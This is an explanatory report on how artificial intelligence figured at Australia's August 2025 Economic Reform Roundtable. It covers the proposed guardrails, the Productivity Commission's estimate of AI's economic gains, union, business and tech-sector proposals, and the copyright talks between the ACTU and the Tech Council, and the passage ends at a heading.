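# Artificial intelligence at Australia's Economic Reform Roundtable, August 2025

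## What was the Economic Reform Roundtable, and why was AI on its agenda?

The Economic Reform Roundtable was a meeting on economic policy that Jim Chalmers, the Australian Treasurer, chaired at Parliament House in Canberra from 19 to 21 August 2025. The press often called it the productivity roundtable. Chalmers wanted leaders from business, unions, civil society and government to agree on directions for reform in three areas: productivity, resilience in the face of global uncertainty, and a stronger, more sustainable budget (Australian Treasury, 2025). Artificial intelligence shared a session with innovation on the second day, and AI was among the topics on which the guests disagreed most.

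A long period of weak productivity growth prompted the meeting. Productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of work and capital, and over time it largely determines how fast real wages can rise. In December 2024 Chalmers commissioned five inquiries from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic research and advisory body. In his terms of reference, which open the commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), he described Australia's productivity growth in the decade to 2020 as the slowest in 60 years.

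Chalmers kept the roundtable small, with a core group of 23 people at every session and further guests for single sessions, according to the Australian Treasury's *Economic Reform Roundtable agenda* (2025). Hundreds more had asked to attend, he told reporters on 6 August (Australian Treasury, *Press conference, Canberra*, 2025), and local government was among those he could not fit in. The preparation involved many more people, through about 900 submissions, 41 smaller roundtables that ministers ran on particular policies and industries, and a fortnight of talks with 75 chief executives and senior business leaders. Chalmers also lowered expectations, saying that Cabinet would still make the decisions and that people should expect a handful of broad directions, perhaps with a couple of finished policies.

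As treasurer, Chalmers ran economic policy and delivered the annual budget, but his colleagues were responsible for most of the rules affecting AI. Tim Ayres, the industry and science minister, oversaw overall AI policy, and Andrew Charlton assisted him on technology and the digital economy. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, was responsible for copyright. Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, oversaw AI in the public service, and Amanda Rishworth was responsible for workplace law. Chalmers still had a long-standing interest in the subject, and had co-written a book in 2017 on technology and the labour market. In an article for The Guardian, *Australia shouldn't fear the AI revolution* (2025), he said he put AI on the agenda because it had major implications for all three of the roundtable's themes.

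### The unfinished guardrails

Australia had no general AI statute in mid-2025, though privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and copyright law each covered some uses of AI. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, proposed mandatory guardrails, meaning binding safety duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. In the consultation paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the government called the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

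The ten guardrails aimed to prevent harm. Husic outlined the main duties when he launched them, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*. Organisations would have to assess and plan for the risks of their systems, test the systems, make clear when people were dealing with AI, and ensure that a person could take over. A voluntary standard released the same day let companies start similar practices immediately.

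Whether a use counted as high-risk depended on its likely effect on people's rights, health, safety and legal position. In the department's workplace examples, software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would qualify, a rostering system that ignores an employee's caring duties might, and software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. The government also proposed to cover all general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, because nobody can foresee every use customers will find for them.

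Husic left open whether Parliament should amend existing laws field by field, pass framework legislation with matching amendments elsewhere, or enact a single AI Act for the whole economy. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, in its *Final report* (2024), favoured the single Act that November. The committee, which had a Labor chair, also wanted the definition of high-risk AI to cover any use that affects people's rights at work. The independent senator David Pocock, in his *Additional comments* (2024), urged the government to introduce a guardrails bill in the next sitting period.

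The government introduced no bill before the election of 3 May 2025. Labor won, and ten days later Husic lost his ministry and Ayres took over. Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, dates the end of the proposal to that reshuffle. Ministers had not announced its end by August, and Information Age, in *AI laws should be a last resort*, still described the government as preparing to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated Act. The Australian Government (2026) did not table a response to the Senate committee until 1 April 2026.

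### The Productivity Commission's interim report

The Commission released *Harnessing data and digital technology* on 5 August, two weeks before the roundtable, as an interim report open to comment. It made three draft recommendations on AI. The government should finish and publish its gap analyses, which are reviews of existing laws to find the AI harms they do not cover. It should write AI-specific rules only as a last resort, where adapting existing frameworks or writing technology-neutral rules would not work. It should also pause the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete.

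The main argument was that the guardrails would duplicate existing regulation. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its own rules, so device makers would have to prove the same things twice for no gain in safety. Parliament had already addressed sexual deepfakes without an AI law by banning the sharing of any sexual image without consent, real or fake. The Commission similarly responded to worries about employers by noting that awards and enterprise agreements already require consultation over major workplace change.

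The Productivity Commission's evidence that the guardrails were holding back investment was weaker. Industry groups and companies said they were, but the Commission conceded that it could not tell how far these worries had reduced investment. Some of them also disliked having no rules. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know the timetable for the guardrails and who would carry the legal risk. Montu, a healthcare company, thought that a lack of clear regulation created risks of its own. A pause would not obviously help either company. The Commission replied that ministers could reassure business by declaring a strong preference for technology-neutral rules, which would make a costly economy-wide regime look unlikely.

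Most of the headlines focused on the figure of $116 billion. The Commission reached it by revising a deliberately cautious estimate from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist. Both calculations use Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in multifactor productivity across the whole economy equals the share of activity affected multiplied by the gain within that share. Multifactor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

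| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Share of exposed tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain to the whole economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision at 2022 prices, which assumed that each firm builds its own system. The Commission assumed that half of adoption would use custom systems, profitable for 50% of exposed tasks as computing gets cheaper, and half would use ready-made products, profitable for 90%, giving an average of 70%. Acemoglu also counted only labour savings, so he multiplied 21.5% by labour's share of income, a little over half. The Commission assumed that in half of cases AI would save capital too (for example, a programmer who works faster uses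 less laptop and office time per unit of output), and in those cases it counted the full 21.5%.

Dividing 2.3% by labour's 53% share of income gives a rise in labour productivity of about 4.3%, which is $116 billion when applied to one year's GDP of $2.67 trillion. The $116 billion is therefore an increase in annual output reached after ten years, although people could easily read "over the next decade" as meaning a ten-year total. Most of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from the adoption rate. Using his 23% rate and leaving everything else unchanged gives about $38 billion.

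The $116 billion figure is also an estimate of what AI might be worth, with or without guardrails. The Commission said it had not been able to estimate the effect of its AI reforms directly, so the figure does not measure what regulation would cost the economy.

Critics objected to both the number and its use. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, accused the Commission of using over-optimistic projections "to dodge proper AI rules", as Cyber Daily reported in *Chalmers & Productivity Commission bullish on AI, but others not so sure*. CPA Australia, an accountants' body, agreed with the Commission about over-regulation but said that many small firms lacked the time and expertise to adopt AI. That objection concerns the weakest part of the calculation, since firms can take years to automate a task even when it would be profitable. After the roundtable, the media and arts union MEAA questioned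 another assumption, that higher productivity leads to higher wages, in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025).

The estimate may also be too low. Most of the other studies the Commission reviewed found larger gains, some as high as 13%, and much of the task-level evidence came from older and weaker models. The Productivity Commission's final report, also titled *Harnessing data and digital technology*, kept the 2.3% and 4.3% figures and the warning of considerable uncertainty.

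The Commission asked a question about copyright but made no recommendation. Training an AI model involves copying the works in its training data, at least temporarily, and in Australia that generally requires the copyright owner's permission. A text and data mining exception would remove this requirement where the use was fair. The Commission's own notes did not present the exception as urgent. Companies train the large models overseas, beyond the reach of Australian copyright law, and would probably keep offering them in Australia with or without it. The exception was more likely to benefit universities or medical technology firms that might build smaller, specialised models in Australia.

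### Chalmers' "middle path"

Chalmers had been leaning towards light regulation since June. Read and Coorey (2025) reported in the Financial Review article *Treasurer Jim Chalmers Backs Light-Touch AI Rules in Productivity Push* that he was focused on what AI could do for productivity rather than on guardrails, a position closer to that of business than to that of the unions.

His article in The Guardian on 4 August was more sympathetic to workers but took a similar position. He wrote that the government would regulate as much as necessary to protect people and otherwise as little as possible. He listed five next steps, none of them a new law: confidence in AI, skills, investment in data infrastructure, competition and local capability, and better public services. He acknowledged that the economics were uncertain, citing Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% over a decade alongside private forecasts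 up to 30 times higher.

At the press conference on 6 August, he described the government's approach as a "sensible middle path" between the "let it rip crowd" and people who wanted to pull the doona over their heads. He said the Commission's broad directions were largely consistent with his own. When reporters asked him to commit to the gap analysis, he said he was not ticking off individual recommendations. They also asked about the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) proposal for AI Implementation Agreements, under which employers would reach enforceable agreements with staff before introducing AI. He replied that the government listened to everybody.

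He went a little further on television that evening, in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025). He cared less about whether the rules sat in one Act or several existing ones than about what they did, and he would not say that Husic, who still wanted a single Act, was wrong. He said "we need to be realistic" about giving workers an effective veto over new AI, but insisted that they should have a say in how they do their jobs. He was firmest on copyright, saying that the government had no plans to change or weaken it and that he did not think Australia's chances of attracting data centres depended on doing so.

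The middle path ruled out very little, because hardly anyone at the roundtable was going to argue for no rules or for no AI. It committed Chalmers to training workers and to preferring fewer rules over more, and his separate assurance on copyright had some value for artists and publishers. But it left unions unsure whether their agreements had any chance, and business unsure whether the guardrails had been abandoned. On 20 August, during the roundtable, *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (Startup Daily, 2025) relayed reports that ministers were moving to drop a dedicated AI Act and that Labor's caucus had split over it.

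### The leaked Treasury advice

Five days before the meeting opened, the ABC reported that it had seen Treasury advice listing outcomes for cabinet to consider afterwards. The list included a pause on changes to the National Construction Code, faster housing approvals and a plan involving AI. Olbrycht-Palmer reports in *Leak proves much-hyped economic roundtable 'choreographed', Opposition Leader Sussan Ley says* that Ley, the Opposition Leader, said the whole exercise was "being choreographed" and that statements were ready to go out.

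A spokesperson for Chalmers replied that the government was not pre-empting ideas from the roundtable and that Treasury was preparing for them "as you would expect", Accounting Times reported. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese denied that the result was fixed, as Michael West Media reported in *'Not a fix'* (2025). Economists and business groups also played down the leak, with some reason, since officials who had read 900 submissions could hardly avoid forming a view of what might come out of the meeting. But a list of outcomes written in advance did not fit well with Chalmers' invitation to work out the next steps together.

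The leak mattered less for AI than the headlines suggested. Olbrycht-Palmer described the item as a plan to use AI to process building approvals, while Accounting Times described it as a national AI plan to cut environmental red tape and address a backlog of 30,000 housing applications. By either account, officials wanted to use AI to clear paperwork. The published descriptions did not cover the guardrails, copyright or the introduction of AI at work, the issues that unions, employers and technology companies were preparing to fight over.

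## What did unions, business groups and the technology sector ask for?

The ACTU, the national body for Australian unions, wanted employers to reach an agreement with their staff before introducing AI. Employers' groups thought existing law was enough, and suspected the unions of trying to control which technology a company could use. The technology industry agreed with the employers about regulation, but its most urgent request was a change to copyright law. Unions, record companies and media employers opposed that change.

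### AI Implementation Agreements

The ACTU's assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, announced the union proposal on 29 July in its *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025). Employers would have to reach an AI Implementation Agreement with their workforce before introducing new AI. The agreement would include guarantees on job security, training and retraining, openness about how the employer used the technology, privacy, and the collection and use of data. The ACTU did not exempt small firms or minor uses, or define what counted as new AI.

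To enforce the agreements, Mitchell wanted Parliament to pass a national AI Act and create a National AI Authority, a regulator with the resources to support them. Mitchell also wanted the government to withhold money, including research and development incentives and government contracts, from any employer without an agreement. This would affect companies very unevenly, because a defence supplier could lose most of its income while a café chain with no public contracts would lose almost nothing.

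His case was largely economic. He argued that workers know how their jobs are done and will not embrace AI if they think they will lose those jobs to it. He said research showed that productivity gains came when employers involved and protected workers, but he did not name the research. He also argued that good employers were already consulting properly, and that the agreements would protect them by holding their competitors to the same standard. He wanted the gains to be shared, too. When the Productivity Commission's interim report came out a week later, Accounting Times quoted him as saying that it would turn Australia into a small United States "where tech bros get all the benefits".

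The ACTU said the agreements would compel employers to consult their staff, but it also said employers would have to reach agreement, which is a stricter requirement. An employer who only has to consult can still go ahead after hearing staff objections. If agreement is required, the employer cannot go ahead without it unless someone else has the power to settle the dispute, and the ACTU did not say in July who that would be.

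The unions' earlier policy, the ACTU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests an answer. It called for the Fair Work Act, the main national workplace law, to include a clear power to arbitrate disputes about AI's impact on work. If an arbitrator could set the terms when talks failed, staff would have a strong bargaining position but no final veto. Without arbitration, they would have something close to the effective veto that Chalmers was reluctant to grant.

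Employers were most alarmed by the same policy's demand that workers be able to refuse AI that was not in the public interest. *ACTU Advocates for Workers' Right to Refuse AI Use* (Marin-Guzman, 2025) reported the demand in the Financial Review in June. The main clause covered only fields where AI would be inappropriate or too risky, and its one example was medical decision-making. But the ACTU also wanted to remove any barrier to workers deciding how they would work with technology, which could cover almost anything. Mitchell did not repeat the right to refuse in his July announcement.

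Other demands in the 2024 policy indicate what unions hoped to write into the agreements. They wanted reasonable limits on surveillance, and an explanation of who made a decision about a worker, how and why. They planned to bargain for "AI productivity clauses" so that pay would rise with output. Where job losses were unavoidable, they wanted workers to get compensation, retraining and help to find other work.

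The ACTU also commissioned a survey for the roundtable. According to the ACTU's *Australian management dragging down productivity* (2025), 51% of workers said that changes in technology and AI meant they needed more skills and training from their employers. Only 55% of managers had asked staff how to improve the way they worked. Sally McManus, the ACTU's secretary, used the results to argue that poor management was a major cause of slow productivity growth.

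The survey gives modest support to the union case. The ACTU called it nationally representative but published the results without a sample size, and McManus had said in the ACTU's *Australian Unions launch Workplace Truths survey* (2025) that it was open to all workers. The published results also did not show whether workers wanted enforceable agreements, and they support a demand for training and better managers at least as well as they support the union case.

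### What workplace law already required

Employers already had to consult their staff about many uses of AI. The unions described this duty in the ACTU's *AI* (2026), a warning to employers issued the following February. Once an employer decides to adopt AI that is likely to change people's jobs or how they do them, it must consult the workers and their representatives straight away, and before it puts the AI into use. Many enterprise agreements, which are collective agreements covering a particular workplace or company, go further by requiring consultation before the decision or including specific terms on AI.

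| | Existing basic duty, as the ACTU describes it | AI Implementation Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A decision to adopt AI that is likely to change jobs | The introduction of any new AI technology |
| When talks happen | After the decision, before use | Before introduction |
| What the employer must do | Consult | Reach agreement |
| Subject of the talks | Avoiding job losses, retraining | Guarantees on jobs, training, transparency, privacy and data |
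| Consequence of refusing | Dispute proceedings | Enforcement under an AI Act, loss of government funding |

The need for agreement is the biggest change, but timing may matter nearly as much. Once a company has chosen a product and signed a contract, it has little reason to change its mind because of what staff say. The ACTU had complained about this in its 2024 policy and called for consultation before final decisions, "not after".

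It is less clear how many workers the existing duty to consult covers. The ACTU says it applies to all employers. The Productivity Commission had said it was found in awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, and in enterprise agreements. In *Inquiry into the operation and adequacy of the National Employment Standards* (2026), the Finance Sector Union asked for a duty to consult on major change to be included in those standards, which are the statutory minimum conditions. This suggests that some workers lack firm protection.

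Unions already had some official support for stronger consultation before the roundtable. The ACTU's *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* (2024) notes that the Senate committee on AI had recommended consultation rights over new AI systems and a duty on employers to identify and reduce the risks. Compulsory agreement would go much further than consultation.

### The employers' case

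Innes Willox, who would be at the roundtable, replied almost immediately. He was chief executive of the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association. In the association's *ACTU demand for union-led AI regulatory regime would stifle innovation, undermine productivity*, he called the proposal a "stalking horse" for more union power at work. He mainly objected that unions would decide whether and how Australian industry could adopt AI. He thought worker involvement would help in some cases but would be neither feasible nor desirable in others.

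Willox also objected to using government contracts as leverage, saying public money should not prop up businesses because they had struck union deals. That is a reasonable worry about value for money. But the ACTU had referred to agreements with an employer's workforce and had not said that a union would have to sign them, though unions would probably negotiate many of them. Tim Wilson, the Opposition's industrial relations spokesman, took a similar position to Willox, saying the government would probably try to unionise workers instead of embracing the technology, according to Meacham in *Unions call for stricter AI restrictions in workplaces*.

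The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, had published a fuller plan in June. *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (2025) proposed 16 actions to make the country a global leader in AI by 2028. The council wanted the government to enforce existing laws and review them for gaps, which it thought ministers had not yet done properly. In its view, only "clear and compelling evidence" of shortcomings would justify a framework law on AI.

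Under the Business Council's proposal for such a law, existing regulators would apply common rules in their own industries, and companies would identify their own high-risk uses, in fields such as healthcare, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Uses identified as low-risk would face no oversight. The law would exclude general-purpose models, which the government's mandatory guardrails would have covered. The Business Council also wanted an AI Safety Institute to test systems and develop standards, but with no power to regulate.

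The report gave thin evidence that existing law was enough. It estimated that current legislation solved "perhaps 80 per cent" of potential issues, citing a page of Senate testimony. Even if that is right, about a fifth of the problems remain, and the figure doesn't show whether AI at work is among them. In its warning about Europe, the report wrongly blamed EU rules for an 18-month delay to Llama 4, a family of models that Meta had released only two months before the report appeared.

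Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, welcomed the Productivity Commission's interim report in August and said an alliance of nearly 30 industry groups backed the Commission's approach (*Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*). He accused the ACTU of "trying to cut off Australia from global technology change". This was unfair, because the ACTU wanted conditions on the use of AI at work and repeatedly said that AI could bring benefits.

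The alliance had members from banking, farming, mining, retail and the universities, but it also included the Business Council, Ai Group and the Tech Council, so its support was not independent of theirs. AI was also not its main concern. In a statement the day before the roundtable, the Alliance of Industry Associations (2025) asked for a 25% cut in red tape by 2030, faster planning and project approvals, more investment and innovation, and tax reform, but did not mention AI.

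One alliance member, CPA Australia, wanted more help for small firms. Its *Cautious approach to AI regulation welcome, but business support is key* (2025) criticised the Commission for not recommending meaningful investment in business support. In June, the Business Council had asked for a large increase in the National AI Centre's $21.6 million four-year budget, partly to pay for grants and regional advice centres.

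### The Tech Council's case

The Tech Council of Australia is the technology industry's main lobby group. Its chair, Scott Farquhar, who co-founded the software company Atlassian, set out his requests in a speech at the National Press Club on 30 July. Startup Daily published an edited version as *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia's AI future and techno optimism* (Farquhar, 2025). Farquhar argued that Australia could host data centres for all of Southeast Asia. He said it had land, energy, engineers and a strong legal system, while Singapore had stopped approving new data centres because it was running out of power and land.

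Copyright was the first barrier on his list. He said American law allows some copying as fair use and European law has exceptions for text and data mining, so AI companies could train their models there but not in Australia. He argued that Australian copyright holders earned nothing extra from this and the country lost the investment. He asked the Attorney-General to amend the law urgently, saying this change alone could unlock billions of dollars. The Business Council also backed a text and data mining exception. It considered the Attorney-General's Department too focused on harm and wanted the government to move the work from there to the industry department.

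Farquhar did not explain in the speech where the billions came from. He said himself that Australia already did well on the factors that decide where companies build data centres, including cost, talent and green power. The Business Council cited a projection that Australian data centre capacity would grow from 1,350 megawatts in 2024 to 3,100 by 2030, and did not say that this growth depended on changing copyright law. Such a change might attract companies that want to train models in Australia, but there is much less reason to think that investment in data centres in general depended on it.

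The European comparison was also less helpful to him than it sounded. The Business Council explained in its own report that European copyright owners can opt out of the exception for commercial users. An Australian exception on the same terms would let copyright owners withhold their work, but they would have to opt out to do so.

His other requests were less contentious:

- **Skills.** Farquhar proposed "Tech Trades", practical qualifications taking 6 to 12 months, for work such as building data centres and installing batteries. People could later go on to become fully qualified electricians or plumbers, and he asked unions for their support.
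- **Digital embassies.** Foreign governments could store important data in Australia under their own laws.
- **Government services.** Agencies would let outside software connect to their systems. An AI agent trained on past building applications could tell people within minutes how likely theirs was to succeed, an idea close to the one in the leaked Treasury advice.

He thought that current regulation was broadly fit for AI and that uncertainty about future laws was already deterring investors. In the week of the meeting, Damian Kassabgi, the Tech Council's chief executive, told Dudley-Nicholson in *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*, "We don't need an AI act." He wanted regulators trained to apply existing laws instead.

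Farquhar also said that adopting existing AI tools could add up to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. This estimate is separate from the Productivity Commission's $116 billion. The Business Council traced the $115 billion figure to a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council, whose estimate for slower adoption was $45 billion.

### The creative industries' objection

Annabelle Herd, who ran both the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) and the body that licenses recordings for broadcast and public use, rejected the premise that the law was holding anyone back. She said in a statement from ARIA (2025) that the existing rules already let AI companies negotiate licences, and that an exception would give them the same material for free. Mitchell took her side, saying in the ACTU's *Unions and media bosses align on protecting creative workers and their industries* (2025)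 that unions and news and creative employers all opposed any weakening of copyright. The ACTU's 2024 policy had gone further, calling for AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they trained on.

Farquhar defended his position in a television interview with Sarah Ferguson, reported in Startup Daily's *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar says it's cool to lift Atlassian's IP* (2025). She asked whether he would have let another business use Atlassian's intellectual property without paying. He said he would if the use was transformative, but he would object if somebody used it to compete with him directly.

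Farquhar conceded much to the artists with that answer. A model trained on thousands of songs can produce music that competes with their writers, even if it copies none of the songs closely. Farquhar thought that a person making a new song with an AI tool was "probably fair use", but he did not explain why this indirect competition should matter less than the direct competition he would object to.

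### What the proposals would mean for a rostering tool

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to buy AI software that predicts how busy each shop will be, assigns shifts and records how fast people work. Under the existing basic duty, managers could choose the product and then consult staff about its effects. Staff might ask for more predictable hours or limits on the use of the speed data. Managers would have to consult them properly but could still refuse their requests.

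Under the ACTU's proposal, the chain would need an agreement before using the software. The chain would have to explain how it used the software, protect the data, and give guarantees on jobs and retraining. If Parliament also adopted the ACTU's 2024 policy, a worker who lost shifts could demand reasons for the decision and challenge it, and the company could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

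The Business Council's approach would change nothing immediately. Discrimination, privacy and safety laws would apply to the supermarket chain's software as they do to a human manager, and the government would act only if a review found a gap. Even under a framework law, the chain would judge for itself whether the software was high-risk. The Tech Council would also rely on existing law, with better-trained regulators. Its copyright request would not affect the supermarket's staff.

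Employers would expect the ACTU's version to cause delay and to give unions leverage over pay and other matters that have little to do with the software. It would also be hard to define which software counts as AI, because many rostering programs use none and suppliers can add it to an old product in an update. Geoff Webb, an AI researcher at Monash University, told Dudley-Nicholson that AI-specific laws would encourage lawyers to argue that "something's not an AI system". He preferred laws that covered any system doing the same thing. For the supermarket, that would mean a rule about automated rostering and monitoring, whether or not the software used AI.

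Unions would expect the employers' version to leave staff arguing about a decision managers had already made. A worker whose hours had become erratic might have no legal complaint, since a bad roster is often lawful. Many workers seem to share the worry. *Surging worker anxiety about artificial intelligence* (2026), from the state union body Unions NSW, reported that 69% of 1,507 workers wanted tougher regulation of AI at work, including consultation and limits on surveillance. Unions NSW had an interest in the result, and workers who support consultation do not necessarily support compulsory agreement.

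Neither side offered much evidence from real workplaces. Willox gave no example of consultation blocking a useful tool, and Mitchell gave no example of an agreement making a tool work better. The most useful evidence available is the enterprise agreements that already require consultation before a decision, which suggest that at least some employers can accept it. A general duty to consult before a decision would address much of the unions' complaint about the supermarket without giving anyone a veto.

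### Where they already agreed

The ACTU, Farquhar and the Business Council all wanted more training. The ACTU wanted it in every agreement, and Farquhar wanted faster routes into the trades. The Business Council proposed a National AI Skills Compact between government, industry and educators, including paid apprenticeships and short courses designed with employers. Companies that joined would give at least 20% of their entry-level AI jobs to people from non-traditional backgrounds.

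More than 80% of white-collar workers in an Australian Services Union survey said nobody had offered them training or consultation on AI (Gramenz, *Workers call for support, training as AI 'irresistible'*).

Unions and employers disagreed about who should be responsible for training. Four employers' groups, including Ai Group and the Business Council of Australia, responded to a report on generative AI from Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's adviser on skills. Their *Joint statement on Jobs and Skills Australia's generative AI report* strongly supported the recommendations on digital and AI skills, and said that the government had a critical role in providing those skills. It rejected the suggestion that employers and workers design the introduction of AI together, which the groups thought too close to a union veto. The ACTU wanted government investment too, but it also wanted each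 employer to be required to guarantee training before introducing AI.

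## What was said about AI at the roundtable, and what did Chalmers announce?

Journalists had to leave the roundtable after the opening remarks, and Shteyman and Wong reported in *Trade and skills under spotlight in 'promising' talks* that participants could not take their phones into the Cabinet room. Almost everything known about the discussion therefore comes from Chalmers and from participants who spoke to reporters during the breaks or afterwards. Most of them had reason to sound constructive or claim a win, so their accounts are better evidence of what each side wanted people to hear than of what the participants as a whole thought.

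### Skills on the first day

Treasury's *Annotated agenda for attendees* (2025) suggested that attendees raise AI training and data centres on 19 August, AI adoption and regulation on 20 August, and AI in government services on 21 August. In his opening address, Albanese named AI as an area that needed longer work and said he did not expect the group to solve everything in three days.

Allegra Spender, an independent MP, told reporters that there was a lot of agreement on helping Australians become confident in using AI. Participants disagreed on who should pay. According to The Guardian's *AI, Red Lines, and the Idea Employers Hated* (2025), the ACTU proposed a 1.5% training levy on businesses with a turnover of $500,000 or more. Willox said it would affect more than 70,000 businesses and raise about $4.5 billion, and that a similar levy between 1990 and 1996 had distorted the market. Black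 wanted the government to pay for incentives instead. The levy was for training in general, but it would have been an obvious way to fund the AI training that participants said they wanted.

### The AI session

Danielle Wood, the chair of the Productivity Commission, opened the second day. She said AI could raise the average worker's income by $4,300 a year over the next decade, according to The Guardian's *AI Doom, Nature Laws, and Solving the Housing Problem* (2025). Dividing the Commission's $116 billion by Australia's 27 million people gives almost exactly the same figure, so it is probably extra output per person, not extra pay per worker. McManus told reporters that day that AI might raise productivity but "may also just boost profits".

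Chalmers seems to have adjusted his message on AI. A draft of his remarks, which Treasury released with the agenda, presented AI only as a way to raise productivity, living standards and resilience. In *Opening remarks, Economic Reform Roundtable day 2, Parliament House, Canberra* (Chalmers 2025), he also spoke of minimising the risks "to workers and communities, and to our content". Treasury had not included copyright in its suggested topics for the session.

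The session on AI and innovation was due to run from 2.50 to 5.10 that afternoon. Robyn Denholm, who chaired both Tesla and the government's review of research and development, joined as a guest, as did Ming Long, chair of the national science agency, CSIRO. The seating plan also included Ayres and Gallagher, as well as Mitchell, who had announced the ACTU's proposal. It did not include Rowland or Rishworth, the ministers responsible for copyright and workplace law. Nobody on the plan represented the music, publishing or news industries.

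Both unions and employers said afterwards that the discussion had gone better than they expected. McManus said nobody wanted AI to destroy jobs or to steal the work of creatives, journalists and academics, Shteyman reported in *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal*. Willox said he had pointed out that business owners also faced risks and were looking at "their own future or extinction". They agreed on what to avoid, but neither reported any movement on whether employers should need their workers' agreement before introducing AI.

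McManus softened her position on the form of regulation. The ACTU still wanted a comprehensive AI Act, but she said it cared more about a fair outcome than about a specific mechanism. Chalmers had said something similar on television two weeks earlier, and her statement made it easier for him to postpone the choice between one Act and existing law.

Reporters disagreed about how much AI had mattered. The Guardian said it dominated the first day's discussions, while Capital Brief's *AI was not the main event* called it "barely a sideshow". The timetable partly supports Capital Brief's view. AI shared a session of two hours and twenty minutes with innovation policy, out of 29 hours of discussion over the three days by Chalmers's count.

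### The Commonwealth Bank's reversal

During the same week, the Commonwealth Bank reversed a decision to cut 45 call centre jobs. The bank had introduced an AI voice bot, which it said would reduce calls. It admitted that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the employees. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, was in the roundtable's core group. The Finance Sector Union claimed a victory and repeated its call for protection for white-collar workers whom AI might replace.

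Both sides had lacked a workplace example like this. It supports consulting staff before a decision, since the people answering the phones were well placed to know whether the bot was reducing their work. It is weaker support for compulsory agreements, because the bank backed down without any new law. Employers could reasonably cite it as evidence that existing pressures work, although staff had already been told they were losing their jobs.

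### AI in the public service

On the third day, Treasury invited participants to discuss AI in a session on government services and spending. The frankest remarks about AI came from Steven Kennedy, head of the Prime Minister's department and Australia's most senior public servant. Middleton (2026) recounts them in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* but does not specify the session in which Kennedy made them.

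Kennedy told the room that the government had tried to stop public servants from using personal AI accounts for work, "and we can't", because so many were already using them. While the government developed its own system, staff could use commercial models as long as they entered nothing classified, identifying or too specific. One participant, who had been working on data security, was taken aback that personal accounts were used with government information at all. Another, who knew how widely companies were using AI, was surprised that the government was so far behind.

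### The copyright "breakthrough"

McManus and Farquhar spoke about copyright late on Wednesday 20 August. Shteyman writes that they reached a breakthrough at the roundtable, but Smith and Marin-Guzman (2025), in *Tech Council of Australia and ACTU Reach Agreement to Pay*, describe "a quick chat on the sidelines".

On Thursday, McManus told reporters that the two organisations had agreed to give "a real good go" to finding a model under which people were "actually paid for what they produce". This would have been a large change for the Tech Council, since Farquhar had been asking for a copyright exception three weeks earlier.

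MEAA, the media and arts union, went further than McManus. Its chief executive, Erin Madeley, said in *Big Tech agreement to 'Stop Creative Theft' a win for media* that the technology industry had "agreed to stop the theft". She looked forward to negotiating a deal on payment.

Kassabgi, the Tech Council's chief executive, then gave a much more modest account of the talks. The Guardian's *ACTU Claims of Agreement with Tech Firms over AI Training Dismissed* (2025) reports that he hoped to find a path that allowed AI training in Australia with "appropriate protections" for creators, but said that what it looked like "has not been determined or agreed". On Friday, a radio interviewer asked him whether technology companies would pay for training material, and he said it was too early to answer. The same day, McManus called the talks a starting step and agreed that it was too early to say how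 a payment scheme would work.

The disagreement was partly about how to read the same sentence. The ACTU's statement, quoted in Information Age, used almost exactly the same words as Kassabgi's, including "appropriate protections". Those words included the Tech Council's main aim, making AI training possible in Australia, but did not mention payment. A licensing scheme would fit them, and so might a copyright exception with safeguards. The ACTU opposed an exception, so it presumably had licensing or some other payment in mind, but the wording did not commit the Tech Council to either.

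Copyright owners objected that they had not taken part. Herd, of ARIA, asked how anyone could reach an agreement "without copyright holders at the table", and said technology companies should simply comply with the existing law. The Australian Society of Authors and the Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for writers and publishers, wanted access to works to be granted through licences. A News Corp spokesperson told Capital Brief that the Copyright Act already ensured compensation and "requires no change" (*News Corp discredits AI payment talks between ACTU, Tech Council*).

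They had good reason to worry about a deal that sounded generous. Copyright owners can refuse to license a work or set a price for it. MEAA wanted a levy on AI companies, which, depending on its design, could pay creators while removing their power to refuse. Publishers and employers also own much of what journalists and other creative workers produce, so the ACTU could not have given up those rights even if the Tech Council had offered a specific sum.

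The two organisations therefore agreed to keep talking and to aim for some form of protection for creators. This was some progress, because Farquhar had come to Canberra arguing that copyright law was an obstacle to investment. But the Tech Council gave up fairly little, since its request was already unlikely to succeed. Ayres had said on 6 August that the government had no plans to change copyright law for AI (Copyright Agency, 2025). The council's members were also divided. Capital Brief's *Tech Council holds member talks on copyright to find path forward* described it as caught between global technology companies and local members who had expressed support for the creative sector.

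### Chalmers' three lists

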